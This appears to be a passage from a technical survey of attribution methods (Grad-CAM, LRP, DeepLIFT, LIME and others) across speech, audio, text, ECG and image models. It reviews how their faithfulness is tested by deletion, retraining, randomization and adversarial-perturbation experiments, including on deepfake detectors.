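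Taylor and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM doesn't establish what caused a decision, and that a highlighted phoneme may merely coincide with an unusual duration or pitch. Errors in the transcription can also shift the phoneme boundaries. WavLM mixes information across the recording, much as vision transformers do across an image, so a frame's score may reflect sounds from elsewhere in the sentence.

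*Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) scores each word without gradients, by silencing it and measuring how much the probability of the model's prediction falls. In one example, a model classified the action, object and location in the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". Silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the correct location by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered the probability of the correct action by 0.545. When Pastor and colleagues silenced words in order of their scores, the probability of the predicted action fell by an average of 0.619 across the test set, compared with 0.294 for random scores.

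This approach also works for properties that a heatmap can't show. Pastor and colleagues changed the pitch, speed, background noise and reverberation of whole recordings. Adding noise lowered the probability of the predicted action by 0.59 on average, while changing the pitch lowered it by at most 0.04. These results depend on how much noise the researchers added and how far they shifted the pitch, so they don't show that noise matters more than pitch in general.

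### Speech recognisers and audio-language models

A speech recogniser makes a prediction for every letter or word, and each prediction has its own map. Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied DeepSpeech, which chooses one of 28 characters for each short frame of sound. It represents each frame as 26 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. It bases each choice on 19 frames, the current one and nine on either side, so each character's map contains 19 × 26 scores.

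Markert and colleagues propose three ways to reduce these maps to one picture. The first shows only how a frame at a fixed position, such as the current one, affects each character. The second adds up all the contributions to a given character, and the third adds up a given frame's effects on all the characters around it. Sums of signed scores can hide large effects. If a frame contributes 2 to one character and −2 to the next, its total is 0, although changing the frame could alter both characters.

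Markert and colleagues compared three attribution methods and got different results. LRP gave most of the relevance to the ten lowest coefficients, the gradient map marked the lowest and some of the highest, and estimated Shapley values were spread evenly. The researchers preferred LRP because it was fast and detailed, but speed and detail are not evidence that its map was correct.

Many newer speech recognisers write text one token at a time, basing each token on the sound and the text so far. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) explains each token by both. To score the sound, it groups spectrogram cells with similar energy, sets random groups to zero, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Repeating this many times is slow, so researchers often use cross-attention weights instead, which the network already computes to combine parts of the encoded sound when it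 writes a token.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention with SPES on speech recognition and translation, using models of up to 878 million parameters. Cross-attention captured only about half of the input relevance that SPES found. One reason is that the encoder mixes neighbouring sounds before the attention weights apply. But when they scored the encoder's outputs directly, cross-attention still captured at most 52–75% of the relevance, so mixing can't explain the whole gap.

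Audio-language models, which give text answers to questions about a recording, convert the sound into tokens and process them with the words. *Listening with Attention* (2026) introduces LEAF-X, a method for these models and for recognisers such as Whisper. For each output token, it combines the attention to the audio across layers into a curve over time. One version also weights the attention by the output's sensitivity, and another reweights the layers based on what happens when parts of the attention are removed. The curves don't show frequencies. Each curve sums to 1, so a word the model predicted from the preceding text gets the same total score on the audio as a word it could only have taken from the sound.

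*AudioLens* (2025) investigated where such models get information about the sound, such as the speaker's gender. In the final layers, the last token of a prompt usually contained more of this information than the token before it, which suggests that the models don't rely only on what the earlier text tokens had collected. One of the models, DeSTA2, also receives a transcript of the speech, so a map of its audio tokens alone would miss any evidence it got from the transcript.

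### Turning a map back into sound

People can check an explanation of an audio classifier's decision more easily if they can hear it. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a decoder network to select the important part of a recording. The decoder takes the classifier's internal activations and produces a mask over the spectrogram. Training rewards masks that preserve the classifier's decision on the selected part and reduce its confidence on the rest, and it penalises large masks.

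Mel-spectrograms can't be converted back to audio exactly, because they merge neighbouring frequencies. Paissan and colleagues therefore apply the mask to the ordinary spectrogram, then compute a new mel-spectrogram from the result for the classifier. To produce sound, they combine the masked spectrogram with the phase of the original recording. Where two sounds overlap, that phase comes from the mixture, so the extracted sound can contain traces of both.

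Paissan and colleagues tested the method, L-MAC, on recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sounds with added background noise. When they gave the classifier only the selected part, its confidence increased in 36% of cases, compared with 8.5% for Grad-CAM. Removing the selected part lowered the output for the class by 0.20 with L-MAC and 0.17 with Grad-CAM. This second comparison is probably fairer, because L-MAC's decoder was trained directly to make the classifier confident on the selected part. They also replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The L-MAC masks soon changed, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same.

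An optional training stage makes the extracted sounds more pleasant by bringing them closer to the original recording. On mixtures of two sounds, the classifier kept its decision on the selected part in 81% of cases without this stage and in 70% with it. Yet 15 listeners, rating five mixtures from 0 to 100, gave the adjusted version 66.7 and the unadjusted one 64.0. The difference in ratings is small for so few listeners, but it is consistent with the human studies of Grad-CAM, in which people often preferred the less exact map.

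L-MAC explains classifiers that have a fixed list of classes. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends the approach to models that compare a recording with any written label, so a user can ask which part of a recording matches a phrase they choose.

### Text and physiological signals

In text, the features are tokens (words or pieces of words). A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and researchers usually combine the scores for those numbers into one score per token. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) offers gradient maps, integrated gradients and occlusion (removing tokens) for the language model OLMo. The result is a grid with a score for each pair of input and output tokens. Another model then describes the grid in prose, which makes it easier to understand but can introduce errors that aren't in the scores.

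*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) gives each input token one score for the whole answer by explaining the summed log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. It leaves out punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise, so its map would not show that a model had relied on a question mark. Text also lacks an obvious reference input. A black image or a silent recording is a possible input, but the all-zero vector that often serves as a blank token usually corresponds to no word.

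A single sample means little in physiological recordings such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), as in audio waveforms. Vielhaben and colleagues applied DFT-LRP to a network that sorted heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the time map marked the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. The frequency map gave much of the relevance to frequency zero, the average level of the signal. Frequency zero was also the most relevant frequency in 44.3% of all test beats. They conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. However, LRP measures contributions relative to zero, so a high average level can receive a large score even if it hardly varies between patients. Shifting the level and checking whether the predictions change would test this more directly.

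### Video and vision-language models

A video adds time to the image, so a feature can be a pixel in one frame, a whole frame, or a block that spans several frames. In a network with three-dimensional kernels, each feature map also has a time axis, so Grad-CAM's averaging error extends to time. Activity in a map gets the same weight throughout the clip, even if it supports the class early on and counts against it later. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so removing one may not change the output, even when the network depends on what they all show.

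Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, process image patches and words as one sequence, so LRP or integrated gradients can score both at once. With DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, the share of an answer attributed to the picture by adding up the scores depends on two separate references, one for the image and one for the text.

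## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests show for images

Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT will produce a map for almost any network, even if the map isn't faithful. Researchers can prove faithfulness in a few cases, such as HiResCAM on networks with one dense layer. In other cases they have to test it, but they have no list of the pixels the network used to check the map against. Most tests therefore change the image, the training data or the network's weights, and check whether the effects agree with the map.

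### Deletion tests

Becker and colleagues ran a deletion test by silencing the highest-scoring audio samples. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed a version for photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*.

1. Divide the image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top patch with random values and record the class score.
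3. Continue down the ranking for 100 patches, which is 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the fall in the score over all steps and all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements and the angle brackets denote the average over images. Suppose a class score of 10 falls to 6, 4 and 3 as three patches disappear. The area is $(0+4+6+7)/4 = 4.25$. If another map ranks the same patches in an order that gives 9, 6 and 3, the area is only 3, because the score falls later.

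Samek and colleagues ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, with a random order as the control. LRP did best on all three, ahead of deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) and sensitivity maps made from the gradient. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule. On one collection, which differed from the network's training images, the sensitivity maps did worse than the random order. All five researchers had worked on the paper that introduced LRP, but they did not tune its original settings for the test. The test did not include Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, which came later.

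Sensitivity maps do poorly in Samek and colleagues' deletion test, even though gradient-based attacks succeed. Samek and colleagues explain that an adversarial example changes the whole image in one very particular direction, while their test is designed to find patches where almost any change destroys the prediction. An attacker chooses the direction of the change, so a high deletion score doesn't establish that a map would help an attacker.

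Random patches also make an image unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may fall because the patch is strange rather than because information was lost. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, cite earlier work in which blanking or blurring the marked parts of a face could even make a deepfake detector more accurate.

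The choice of filling also affects the result. Black filling leaves black pixels unchanged, so the test can't show whether the network relied on a dark area, and it favours methods that measure contributions from a black reference. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) filled the patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They concede that other fillings would give different measurements.

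### Retraining tests

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester erases the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on images with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy still falls, the erased pixels contained information that the remaining ones lack. The ROAR researchers trained five networks for each method and each amount of erasure. They also checked the procedure on artificial data with known informative features. When a ranking put those features last, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

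Several pixel-level methods did badly in ROAR. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than erasing pixels at random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When Deep SHAP (the version of DeepLIFT that averages over many references), integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation was used to choose which pixels to erase, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. It had also been in the leading group on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which trained 120 networks (three for each of eight methods at five levels of erasure), too many to repeat on ImageNet.

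Grad-CAM may score well partly because its maps are smooth. The 2021 researchers suspected this and blurred the maps of their own method, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise found a persistent bias toward blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are nearly alike, so a network can infer the scattered pixels erased when a map is noisy more easily than the whole areas erased when it is smooth. Grad-CAM's low resolution may therefore raise its score, even though it makes individual pixels harder to locate.

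Another problem is that when two parts of an image contain the same evidence, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, so correctly marking only one may not improve a map's score. Retraining also replaces the network that the map explained. The new network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored, but an attacker has to fool the original, whose weights are fixed. ROAR therefore measures where the images contain information more than how a particular network uses it.

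*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (remove and debias), which avoids retraining. It replaces the removed pixels with values interpolated from the surrounding ones plus a little noise, so that the altered image is less unusual for the original network. Adding retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for removing the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 for removing the least relevant first. This agreement is evidence of consistency, but both rankings could share the same error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the preference for blurry maps in ROAD as well.

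### Randomization tests

A faithful map should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving towards the input, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. In both tests, a map that stays the same can't contain information about what the network learned.

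Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to convolution. They analysed a network with a single random kernel and found that its gradient changes where the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which happens at edges.

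How clearly Grad-CAM passed depends on the measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation were among the methods whose maps changed least as measured by SSIM. This fits what Paissan and colleagues found for sound.

Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 on ReLU networks, but they didn't test LRP or DeepLIFT themselves. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps after they had randomized several blocks of layers, even though the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. With a digit on a black background, for example, every black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape survives while the signs inside it become random, and a heatmap of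 absolute values shows only the shape. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same effect for LRP on a VGG network, where a bird also stayed visible.

The result also depends on the images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a version of the test that Guided Backpropagation passes, in which each picture combines several objects so that different classes depend on different parts of it.

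### Why several LRP rules ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the randomization test to LRP and DeepLIFT and found a more serious fault. On a photograph of both animals, LRP with the z-plus rule produced almost the same map for VGG-16's "Persian cat" output as for its "King Charles spaniel" output. The last layer separates these classes, so a map that doesn't depend on that layer can't explain the choice between them.

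The cause is repeated averaging. At each layer, z-plus multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, which mixes them further. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The pattern that comes out at the bottom is then the same whatever relevances enter at the top, and the top layers can change only its overall size or sign.

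For example, suppose a network has ten layers of three neurons each, and all three inputs are 1. Each neuron weights the neuron in the same position in the layer below by 2, the next one by 1 and the remaining one by −1, with the first position following the third. LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance among those three neurons in shares of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Z-plus drops the negative contribution, so its shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The table gives the input scores when one output starts with a relevance of 1.

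| Rule | Explaining the first output | Explaining the second output |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | 0.335, 0.331, 0.335 | 0.335, 0.335, 0.331 |
| LRP-0 | 7.5, 3.9, −10.4 | −10.4, 7.5, 3.9 |

The z-plus maps for the two outputs are nearly identical, although the outputs depend on the inputs in different ways. LRP-0 gives distinct maps because it includes negative shares, but it also produces large scores of opposite sign, which are the noise the other rules are designed to suppress. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero reference gives the same scores as LRP-0 here because the network has no biases.

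DeepLIFT can also track positive and negative contributions separately, but in linear layers each feeds into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. The common alpha-beta setting of 2 and −1 also converges, despite its negative term. Changing the values to 5 and −4 weakened convergence on VGG-16, but it was still considerable on ResNet-50.

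Sixt and colleagues measured convergence directly by starting the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They used 200 images per network. Every modified backpropagation method they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, with somewhat weaker convergence for the 5 and −4 setting on VGG-16. With z-plus, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem because it takes ordinary gradients at a late layer and passes nothing further down.

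Using different rules for different layers helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues combined LRP-0 on the dense layers with alpha-beta on the convolutional layers. When they randomized VGG-16's weights, whole areas of the map changed in brightness, but the detail inside each area stayed the same. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, and contrastive LRP did not remove the underlying convergence either. These results strengthen the suspicion that z-plus made YAMNet's maps alike in the comparison by Frommholz and colleagues.

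Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because the usual test images contain only one kind of object. If a picture shows only a dog, a map that marks the dog for every class looks correct. The map would probably also do well in a deletion test, because erasing the dog lowers the score for "dog".

### Whether randomization can rank the methods

Binder and colleagues dispute the use of randomization tests to rank attribution methods. Most of them also worked on the original LRP paper, but their arguments can be checked independently. They first point out that deletion tests give conflicting results, with Guided Backpropagation and LRP beating methods that do much better on randomization tests.

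Noise is part of their explanation. SSIM contains the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if either map is random, so a program that returned fresh random numbers for every network would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a gradient map can change completely under randomization partly because it was already noisy. The test can't separate the effect of this noise from real dependence on the weights.

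Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when upper layers are randomized. If the unchanged lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above receive no signal from it, so the patch should score near zero before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so part of the signal survives when that layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their old values. The LRP map barely changed, as a faithful map should if the network itself has barely changed.

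Their last argument, which applies to any ReLU network, is that strong activations tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. If one of two equally large groups of activations is at least five times as strong as the other, then by their theorem the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Areas with strong activations will therefore usually keep high scores.

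These arguments show that a lower similarity score doesn't mean a better method. Binder and colleagues accept randomization as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to the weights at all. But their reply doesn't explain why the cat and spaniel maps were nearly identical. That network's weights weren't randomized, and its logits for the two classes came from different weights, so skip connections and surviving activations can't explain the similarity.

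*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps these methods produce represent the information in the input that the network uses, and do not score how much each input matters. If so, a map could correctly show a bird's outline and still be useless for ranking the pixels inside it, and an attacker with a small perturbation budget would want that ranking.

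### Planted ground truth

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a case where they know the answer, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with artificial DNA and Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with a network that couldn't use part of the image. Cutting off part of the image shows for certain which pixels the network can't use, but not which of the remaining pixels matter most.

Planting a feature is a less certain test than blocking one. If every training picture of a horse has a red square in the corner, the network may learn the square, the horse or both. A map that doesn't highlight the square is wrong only if the network uses the square, so the tester also has to remove the square and see whether the prediction changes.

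Even for a linear model, the correct relevance scores depend on what the map is meant to show. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2018 result that LRP and Guided Backpropagation explain linear models incorrectly when the input contains noise. Suppose one pixel contains a signal of 1 plus noise of 2, and another contains only the noise. The classifier recovers the signal by subtraction, $S = x_1 - x_2 = 3 - 2 = 1$, and LRP-0 gives the pixels 3 and −2. By one standard, the second pixel should score zero because it contains no signal. But changing either pixel by 1 moves the output by 1, so a map that left out the second pixel would mislead an attacker.

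Many studies use hand-drawn outlines or boxes around objects as a substitute for ground truth, despite the objection that Draelos and Carin raised.

### Disagreement between methods and between tests

The choice of test matters more when methods give different maps for the same image. Sarpong and Commey cited a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods, which leaves room for large differences. For example, if one map ranks five regions A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, E, D, C, the correlation is 0.5. Region E is last in the first map but third in the second. An attacker who may change only one region would choose A using the first map and B using the second.

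Which method does best also depends on the test. Guided Backpropagation did well when Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blurred ones, but worse than random in ROAR. It failed the original randomization test but passed the version with several objects. These results can all be right, since the tests measure different things. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They trace many of these conflicts to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the reference or how features are removed.

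### Where the methods stand on transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks and may not hold for other architectures. The gamma rule greatly improved LRP's deletion score on a vision transformer, but it comes closer to z-plus as $\gamma$ grows and may then lose the influence of later layers. A moderate $\gamma$ keeps some negative contributions and may avoid this. The deletion score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does, so evaluations should also compare the maps for different classes on the same image.

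Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT each have several versions, so a benchmark result for either method on a transformer applies only to the version tested. Conflicting results for CP-LRP and AttnLRP on text suggest that a ranking of LRP's transformer rules may also hold only for the amount of input removed in the test.

### Small adversarial changes instead of gaps

Tsigos and colleagues replaced deletion, which leaves conspicuous gaps in an image, with a small attack. They took fake faces that a detector had correctly identified as fake, divided each image into segments, and used an attribution map to choose the top one, two or three. A black-box search then added faint noise to only those segments until the detector classified the image as real or the search ran out of attempts. The further the detector's accuracy fell, the better the map had located sensitive regions.

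They compared Grad-CAM++ with LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE, four methods that alter many parts of the image and record the effect on the output. Before the attack, the detector recognised between 92.4% and 98.2% of the fakes, depending on how they were made. The table gives its accuracy after the attack on the top three segments.

| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
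| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |

The choice of map clearly mattered, and Grad-CAM++ was poor at identifying the top three segments. It did better with only one segment, coming second to LIME on NeuralTextures. LIME had an advantage because it scored the same segments that the attack then changed, while the other maps had to be averaged over them. The table includes no randomly chosen segments for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much any of the maps helped the attack.

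In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025), Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris changed how the four other methods build their maps. They replaced parts of a face with the same parts of a nearly identical-looking adversarial copy, instead of covering or blurring them. Attacking the top three segments in LIME's new maps reduced accuracy on NeuralTextures to 5.6%, compared with 19.7% for the old maps. RISE got worse on two of the four kinds of fake. The researchers regard the maps and the test as independent, because making a map involves altering the whole image while the test alters only the chosen segments. But both use the same kind of search for faint noise, so a map made by measuring the effect of such noise has an advantage in predicting where more of it will work. Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT don't measure that effect.

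## How consistent and faithful the maps are for speech and sound

Researchers can check maps of speech in ways that aren't possible with photographs. They can shift the pitch of a voice without changing the words, or make a fake recording that matches a genuine one moment by moment. In several of these tests, the maps highlighted something the network used, but different methods often disagreed. Most studies covered only one or two of Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT.

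### Spoken digits

Becker and colleagues also trained their spectrogram network to tell male from female speakers, which it did with 95.9% accuracy. LRP placed most of the relevance at low frequencies, which suggested that the network relied on the base frequency of the voice and its first few multiples. To test this, the researchers stretched or compressed the frequency axis by a factor of about 1.5, giving men's voices roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network now classified most recordings as the opposite sex.

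The network therefore used something that shifts when the frequency axis is scaled. The test doesn't isolate the base frequency, because scaling the axis also shifts the resonances of the throat and mouth, which differ between men and women too. Pitch would have been a reasonable guess even without LRP. Each test group contained only six speakers, so the result varied widely between groups (a standard deviation of 12.6 points).

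The digit network and the speaker network produced different maps for the same recording of a woman saying "zero", so the maps depended on more than the recording. Becker and colleagues found the digit maps harder to interpret and could not link them to phonemes.

The evidence for waveforms is weaker. In the deletion test on spoken digits, LRP's lead over random selection means little because random selection is an easy control to beat. When the waveform network was recognising the speaker's sex, its accuracy only started to fall once 60% of the samples, chosen at random, were set to zero. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network follows the envelope, the outline of the loudness over time, which survives scattered gaps but not the removal of the loudest samples. LRP also tends to select loud samples, since its basic rule multiplies by the sample's value, so only its smaller lead over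 loudness-based selection is good evidence for the map. Even that lead could partly come from the clicks created by setting loud samples to zero.

According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), Becker and colleagues also proposed audible heatmaps, but listening to a map doesn't test its faithfulness.

### Phonemes with known positions

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which linguists have marked where every phoneme begins and ends. They made maps to explain a phoneme recogniser's output on one sentence read by 630 speakers. For each phoneme in the output, they checked whether the segment where the speaker said it was among those the map ranked highest.

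Their maps came from LIME, which silences random segments many times, records whether the phoneme still appears in the output, and fits a linear model whose weights become the segments' scores. They also tried two variants. The first silences segments only within a short window that moves along the recording. The second does the same but uses 70-millisecond segments instead of the linguists' segments.

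| Ranking | Correct segment first | Correct segment in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0–3% | 6–12% |
| Original LIME | 40% | 62% |
| Moving window | 49% | 76% |
| Moving window, equal segments | 86% | 96% |

The scoring partly explains the last row. Nearly 40% of the phonemes overlap more than one of the equal segments, and Wu and colleagues counted a hit if any of these segments ranked high enough. They acknowledge that this makes high scores easier to reach. The rule adds little to the score of a random ranking and more to the score of one that lands close to the right place.

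A recogniser can also infer a phoneme partly from its neighbours, because the mouth starts moving towards the next sound early and some sequences are more common than others. A faithful map could therefore rank a neighbour first and be scored as wrong. Wu and colleagues tested no gradient-based method, so their hit rates are not direct evidence about Grad-CAM, LRP or DeepLIFT. The original LIME, however, ranked the wrong segment first more than half the time on one of the simplest speech tasks.

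### Maps from nine training runs

Measuring consistency requires no ground truth. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned wav2vec2, a network pretrained on speech, nine times with different random seeds for each of three tasks. The tasks were recognising a speaker's gender, identifying one of 40 speakers, and identifying the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy averaged 99% or more on every task.

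For each recording, Shen and colleagues took the highest-scoring 20% of features in each network's map and measured how many of them each of the 36 pairs of networks shared. Two unrelated maps would share about 20% of these features by chance. For example, if each map marks 20 of 100 moments, they would have about 4 of those 20 in common.

They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation (removing one part of the input at a time), but not Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or LRP. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement stayed below 50% for most tasks, whether they scored the waveform, the spectrogram or the output of wav2vec2's convolutional layers. The main exception was recognising gender from the convolutional output, where median agreement was about 70%, though agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME on short pieces of sound was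 usually barely better than chance.

Combining the scores into 20-millisecond frames or whole words didn't help, which surprised Shen and colleagues because averaging should remove noise. Removing whole words and measuring the effect produced much higher agreement, but only for commands. The action in a command usually depends on a specific word, so the maps can't differ much. A speaker's gender or identity is audible throughout the recording, and no method was consistently reliable for the tasks of recognizing them.

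Low agreement counts against the attribution methods only if the nine networks use the same evidence. Shen and colleagues assume they do, because the networks started from the same pretrained weights, kept the same convolutional layers and nearly always gave the same answers. But networks can reach the same answer from different cues, especially when the evidence is spread over the whole recording.

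On recordings that at least one network got wrong, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all answers match, was 0.36 for gender and between 0.52 and 0.68 for the other tasks. These values could mean that the networks use different cues, but excluding the recordings that every network got right automatically lowers kappa. A better test would remove the part of a recording that one network's map marks and check whether the other networks' outputs fall as well.

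The size of the disagreement matters more to an attacker than its cause. An attacker who can inspect the target network can compute its map directly and ignore the others. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the map on their own network, and half or more of the moments it marks may be missing from the target's map.

These figures don't directly apply to the three main methods. DeepLIFT can give different results from integrated gradients on a network with attention layers, such as wav2vec2. Grad-CAM maps from the convolutional layers would probably look more consistent, because Shen and colleagues froze those layers and every map would combine the same activations, but this would not make the maps more faithful. The study also doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of audio maps, which is the subject of *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026).

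### Deepfake detectors and partly faked recordings

A listener can check whether a map for "dog bark" marks the bark, but usually can't hear which part of a synthetic voice shows that it is fake. Maps for deepfake detectors therefore need other tests. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP (a randomised relative of integrated gradients) and their own method, GATR. The detector they used feeds the output of wav2vec2 into AASIST, a classifier for fake speech.

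GATR, short for gradient average transformer relevancy, builds its map from attention weights. In each layer, it multiplies the weights $A$ by their gradients, sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's attention heads, the sets of weights that it computes in parallel. It then updates a matrix $R$, which starts as the identity matrix and records how much each token depends on every other:

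$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R, \qquad \bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big].$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The detector has no class token, so GATR takes a weighted average of the rows of $R$, giving more weight to tokens with larger gradients in the last layer. It then stretches the result to the length of the recording.

On ASVspoof 2019, a public test set, Grad-CAM scored speech higher than pauses for both genuine and fake recordings, while DeepSHAP scored pauses higher. To find out which method to believe, Grinberg and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring parts. They then measured the area under the curve of the detector's error rate, which should be large when the highest-scoring parts are replaced first and small when the lowest-scoring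 parts are. They also multiplied each waveform by its map and checked whether the detector's decision stayed the same. The last column of the table gives a measure of how many of the highest scores fell in the fake stretches of recordings from PartialSpoof, a collection of partly fake recordings.

| Method | Noise on highest scores | Noise on lowest scores | Decision unchanged | Top scores in fake stretches |
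|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 94.5% | 43% |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 88.2% | 44% |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 95.9% | 40% |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 99.8% | 51% |

Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it won most of the comparisons. But it came third when noise replaced the highest-scoring moments, and last in the same test on In-The-Wild, a collection of more realistic recordings. This test most closely resembles an attack on a few selected moments, and GradientSHAP won it on both collections. The paper reports no result for randomly chosen moments, so it doesn't show how much any map helped. The "decision unchanged" column also favours broad maps, as the test of Grad-CAM++ did.

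On the partly faked recordings, GradientSHAP gave genuine stretches higher average scores than fake ones, while the other three methods did the opposite. This doesn't contradict its success in the noise test, because the two tests used different recordings and the noise test counted errors on genuine speech as well as on fakes. An attacker wants to know where a change would alter the decision, which may not be where the speech is fake.

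GATR's results varied by dataset. For fakes in ASVspoof 2019, quiet speech scored highest and pauses lowest, but for fakes in In-The-Wild, loud speech scored highest and quiet speech lowest. Grinberg and colleagues therefore warn against generalizing from a few inspected recordings.

### Ground truth from vocoders

In a second paper, *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations* (2025), Grinberg and colleagues used pairs of recordings to locate the fake parts more precisely. Many speech synthesisers end with a vocoder, a program that turns a spectrogram into a waveform. Running a genuine recording's spectrogram through a vocoder produces a fake with the same speaker, words and timing, so any difference between the two comes from the vocoder. The researchers blurred both spectrograms slightly, computed the relative change in each cell and marked the 5% of cells that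 had changed most.

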